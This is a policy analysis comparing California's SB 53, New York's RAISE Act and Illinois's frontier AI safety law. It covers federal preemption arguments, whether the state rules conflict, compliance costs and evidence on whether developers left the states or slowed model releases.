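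A developer that wants to use the federal standard must first tell Cal OES. The developer then satisfies California's reporting duty by meeting that standard, and violates California law if it doesn't. Because guidance documents qualify, a federal guideline that is voluntary elsewhere could become enforceable in California against a developer that chose it.

New York's clause works in much the same way, apart from the copies that developers must send the state. The two states might still have reached different answers on the June draft. Its deadlines of 15 days for ordinary incidents and 24 hours for imminent danger match California's, so Cal OES could have accepted them. New York's office could have refused, because its own deadline for ordinary incidents is three days.

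These clauses cover only incident reports, so a developer would still need frameworks and transparency reports that satisfied state law. They would become irrelevant if Congress barred states from regulating incident reporting. They would be most useful if Congress set minimum standards that states could exceed, or if a federal agency issued reporting guidance before Congress acted.

### The case for federal rules only

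The strongest policy argument for leaving frontier AI regulation to the federal government is national security. OpenAI made this argument in its August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, and the Trump administration presents a single national framework as necessary to keep pace with China. The risks these laws address include biological and nuclear weapons, and the federal government holds most of the relevant secrets and laboratories.

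The federal government also has more of the necessary expertise. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun making voluntary agreements with developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An emergency office in Sacramento is poorly equipped to judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent would work. A state also cannot negotiate with foreign governments about models trained abroad.

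The industry mainly argues that having many separate sets of state rules is costly. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

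That number is a poor measure of SB 53's effects. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. Most of the laws the association counted do not concern frontier developers. A rule that makes a few large companies publish safety documents is unlikely to stop a hospital or a shop from using their products.

Obernolte makes a better case for uniformity. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he argues that his bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". One good federal law would spare companies duplicate paperwork and protect people in every state. This is a reason to pass such a law, but it doesn't support a moratorium that would remove state rules without replacing them.

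### The case for state action

Alan Butler, EPIC's president, defends state laws mainly because Congress has not acted. He calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can respond to new problems while the federal government does nothing. He also argues that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. Congress's record supports his first point. In September 2026, according to Saxena, Obernolte described the process as "frustratingly slow", and none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

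The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for the argument that states serve as laboratories. Its sponsors took the definitions and much of the structure from existing state laws, then changed parts that had worked badly, such as the requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control counts as an incident. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no experience with SB 53 to learn from.

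Public opinion gives states another reason to act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey shows demand for regulation, but not a preference for state over federal rules.

California has a further claim because many of the leading companies are based there. Its courts have clear authority over them, its Attorney General can demand their documents, and many of the employees who might report a problem live in the state. New York has fewer developers and has to rely more on the argument that it is protecting residents who could be harmed in a disaster. Any state could make that argument, which could lead to the many separate sets of rules that worry the industry.

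## Whether the state laws conflict or drive developers away

Opponents of state rules on frontier AI predicted that the rules would contradict one another and that developers would leave the states that adopted them or slow their work. There is now some evidence on both predictions, but the evidence on the first is much better.

### What counts as a conflict

Two laws conflict in the strict sense when a company cannot obey both. If New York required developers to publish every incident report and California made publishing one illegal, no developer could comply in both states.

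Laws that differ only in strictness don't conflict, because a company that meets the strictest one satisfies them all. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident in one state and 15 days in another can report everywhere within 72 hours. If one state adds a duty that the others lack, such as an audit, the developer has to spend more money but can still obey the other states' laws.

By this definition, laws can be compatible and still burden developers heavily. Even New York's original ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have conflicted with SB 53, because a developer could have obeyed both laws by holding the model back, though at enormous cost.

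### California, New York and Illinois compared

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models nationwide will have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Illinois law takes effect in two stages, with the framework and audit duties starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no later date for transparency reports, so developers will probably have to provide them from the start.

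The table covers only the main points on which the three laws differ.

| Point | California | New York | Illinois | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them, from 2028 | Strictness |
| Risk summaries in transparency reports | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable | Strictness |
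| Giving outsiders a model mainly for research | May require a report | May require a report | Exempt | Strictness |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Strictness |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Separate filing |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Every two years | Every year | Separate filing |
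| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Extra duty |
| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | None | Yes | Extra duty |
| Models covered | No territorial limit | Only those with a link to New York | No general territorial limit | Scope |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Any duty that the standard covers | Optional route |
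| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Size of penalty |

None of these differences is a conflict. If a developer's engineers have good reason to believe at noon on Monday 5 April 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred, New York and Illinois require a report by noon on Thursday, while California allows until 20 April. All three accept a short, plain description, so the company can send nearly the same text to four offices on Thursday.

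The developer gives up twelve days that California would have allowed for investigation. The 15-day deadline will matter little to a company that sells its models in all three states, and California will get earlier reports without changing its law.

The federal route varies most among the states. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, so a federal guideline on incident reports alone could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. A developer that followed that guideline would still have to file separately in Illinois.

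### How far SB 53's wording has spread

The two laws are compatible because New York copied from California's, including its definitions of a foundation model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. In a side-by-side comparison, Gluck calls the transparency report requirements identical except that California also encourages developers to follow industry best practice. Gluck thinks California's "approaches" and New York's "handles" may mean the same thing in practice, although New York's added "in detail" makes that less certain.

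New York also copied some of California's legislative findings. In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature states that it intends to increase transparency, "but" that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. The New York State Senate text has "and" instead of "but" in a nearly identical sentence, while a draft published by the Illinois General Assembly keeps "but".

In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". California's SB 53 already contained the more precise language she wanted.

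The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), introduced in February, borrowed even more from SB 53. It used SB 53's main terms and proposed a public computing cloud, ILCompute, much like the public cluster that SB 53 calls for. The law that Illinois eventually passed kept the terms but not the cloud. Utah's failed HB 286 had used the same thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress adopted the compute threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk.

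Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by states. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

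### Where the laws could still diverge

Lawyers disagree about how much the shared wording helps companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says it should make complying in several states somewhat easier. An article on Mondaq (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline and the new office's power to make rules. The Paypers also notes that the three states' requirements are not uniform.

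Both descriptions are accurate, because the main documents are nearly the same and the filings are not. The shared work matters more for cost. Suppose the framework, testing records and transparency reports cost a developer $6 million a year, and each state's own filings cost another $500,000. If the main documents work everywhere, the cost is

$6 million + (number of states × $500,000),

or $7.5 million for three states and $16 million for twenty. If every state required its own version from scratch, at $6.5 million each, three states would cost $19.5 million and twenty would cost $130 million. The amounts are invented, but they explain why a few more states with copied laws would be a nuisance, while a few with unrelated laws could be a serious expense.

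DIGIT is the most likely source of divergence in the near term because it can add reporting duties. But a rule requiring a particular format for frameworks, for example, would not stop a developer from complying with California's law.

The state laws would strictly conflict only if one state forbade something that another required. Even then, their redaction clauses might let a developer comply with both. California's clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lets developers remove material from the required public documents to comply with "any federal or state law", and New York's has the same words. If California banned the publication of certain test results, a developer could probably redact them from its New York report. But the Illinois clause capitalizes "State", which may mean only Illinois, and New York's clause might not cover additional publications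 that DIGIT required.

Changes to definitions could cause a subtler problem. If California lowered its casualty threshold from 50 to 10 and New York did not, a developer's statement that its model poses no catastrophic risk might be true under New York's definition but misleading under California's. The developer could avoid breaking the law by specifying which definition it meant, but it would have to assess the model against both.

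Legislators have also drafted rules that depart further from SB 53. One Illinois bill would have used the older terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. It would also have exempted models that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. If that version had passed, companies would have needed two sets of assessments, with different rules for when each was due.

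Gounardes's proposal for audits in New York is a milder case. It covers more than the Illinois audit does, so an Illinois audit alone would not satisfy it. One auditing firm could probably do both audits if it met both states' rules on independence, at least until New York began to require accreditation in 2029.

States can prevent some conflicting rules by barring local ones. The Illinois General Assembly made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

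### What opponents predicted about departures

In its August 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. California members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto the bill that month said there was a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. Critics of the RAISE Act predicted in 2025 that developers would withhold their best models from New York, and Bores replied that developers had no economic reason to do so.

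Nobody has been able to test these forecasts, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York replaced the original RAISE Act before its duties began. Both could have stopped a release, whereas any evidence from 2026 comes from a disclosure law.

Moving to Texas would also not have freed a developer from either state's law unless it gave up its customers in California and New York. The more plausible threat was that companies would withdraw their products from those states, but that would mean abandoning two of the largest markets in the country.

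### Where the $366 billion figure comes from

California companies reportedly raised $366 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026, which is evidence against an exodus of developers. The L.A. Times repeated the figure in a November article on the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, describing it as "industry-related" and about 90% of all venture capital in the country.

The number comes from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. An August L.A. Times article, republished by Government Technology as *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), credits PitchBook. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) traces the number to PitchBook data reported by The Wall Street Journal. These accounts therefore amount to a single piece of evidence. The figure also covers all venture capital, including money for defence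 and nuclear energy companies.

The 90% share looks wrong. The August article also reports that California raised three times as much as all the other states combined, which would be 75%. If $366 billion were 90%, the national total would be about $407 billion, but PitchBook had already counted $412.7 billion by the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). A July article quoted in Slashdot's *Billionaire Exodus?* put California's total at just over $335 billion, about 81% of the national figure for the first half of the year.

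The boom is real even at 81%, but it began before SB 53 took effect in 2026. Axios (2026) reports that California's share of American venture capital was 46.9% in 2023, 54.2% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, so the law cannot explain most of that rise.

The totals also depend heavily on a few companies. The venture capital association NVCA (2026) warned that deal values for 2025 were "a bit misleading", because half the money went to 0.05% of the deals. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI raised about half of California's $366 billion. Other California companies raised the remaining half, roughly $183 billion, which is close to the $191.2 billion that NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026) gives for the whole state in 2025.

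The money that went to Anthropic and OpenAI is more useful for judging SB 53 than the rest of the investment, because both companies have the law's heavier duties, while most start-ups have none. Investors who put $183 billion into the two companies evidently did not see the duty to publish a framework as a serious threat to their returns. They might have reacted differently to a law that let the state block a model's release.

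### Company locations and model releases

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it was leaving California because of SB 53. OpenAI asked legislators in August 2026 to strengthen the law, and it was still based in San Francisco when the state sued it that November.

According to Fortune (2026), six of California's 214 billionaires reportedly left the state before 1 January 2026 to avoid a proposed one-time tax of 5% on their wealth, which would have cost the six about $27 billion. They included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, but Google did not move with them. Anyone citing departures from California as evidence against SB 53 would have to exclude those caused by the tax.

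Developers also kept releasing models after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks later, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks after that, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by July. These launches are evidence against a large slowdown, but it is impossible to tell from release dates alone whether paperwork delayed a model by a few days.

A lack of delay could also mean that the law does not constrain anyone. If the Midas Project was right that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, SB 53 failed to delay a launch that it should have delayed. The forecast about New York can't be tested until the RAISE Act takes effect.

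### Why the laws' cost and effect are hard to isolate

Reliable estimates of what the frontier laws cost a developer are scarce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it does not isolate the cost of the frontier laws. If complying in three states cost a hypothetical $7.5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1.5% of it on compliance, and a company with $20 billion would spend less than 0.04%.

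Much of that spending would not be new. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks. Skadden advises developers to look for ways to fit Illinois's rules into the programmes they may already have for California and New York, which suggests that developers can reuse work done for one law to comply with the next.

European law also makes it harder to work out what the state laws cost developers. Cooley groups the American laws with parts of the European Union's AI Act because they require similar risk assessments, reports and governance. OpenAI, for example, uses one framework for both California and Europe, so no one can attribute the framework's whole cost to SB 53.

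The same overlap weakens claims about the laws' benefits. If a company would have published a framework anyway, SB 53 imposed little extra burden on it, but also did little to bring the framework about. The law's clearest addition is the state's power to penalise a developer for breaking its framework.

There are too few frontier developers to separate the law's effect from other influences by comparing those just above $500 million in revenue with those just below. The Illinois audits should be easier to study because, unless New York adopts its own requirement first, the fee a developer pays its auditor in 2028 will result from only one state's law.
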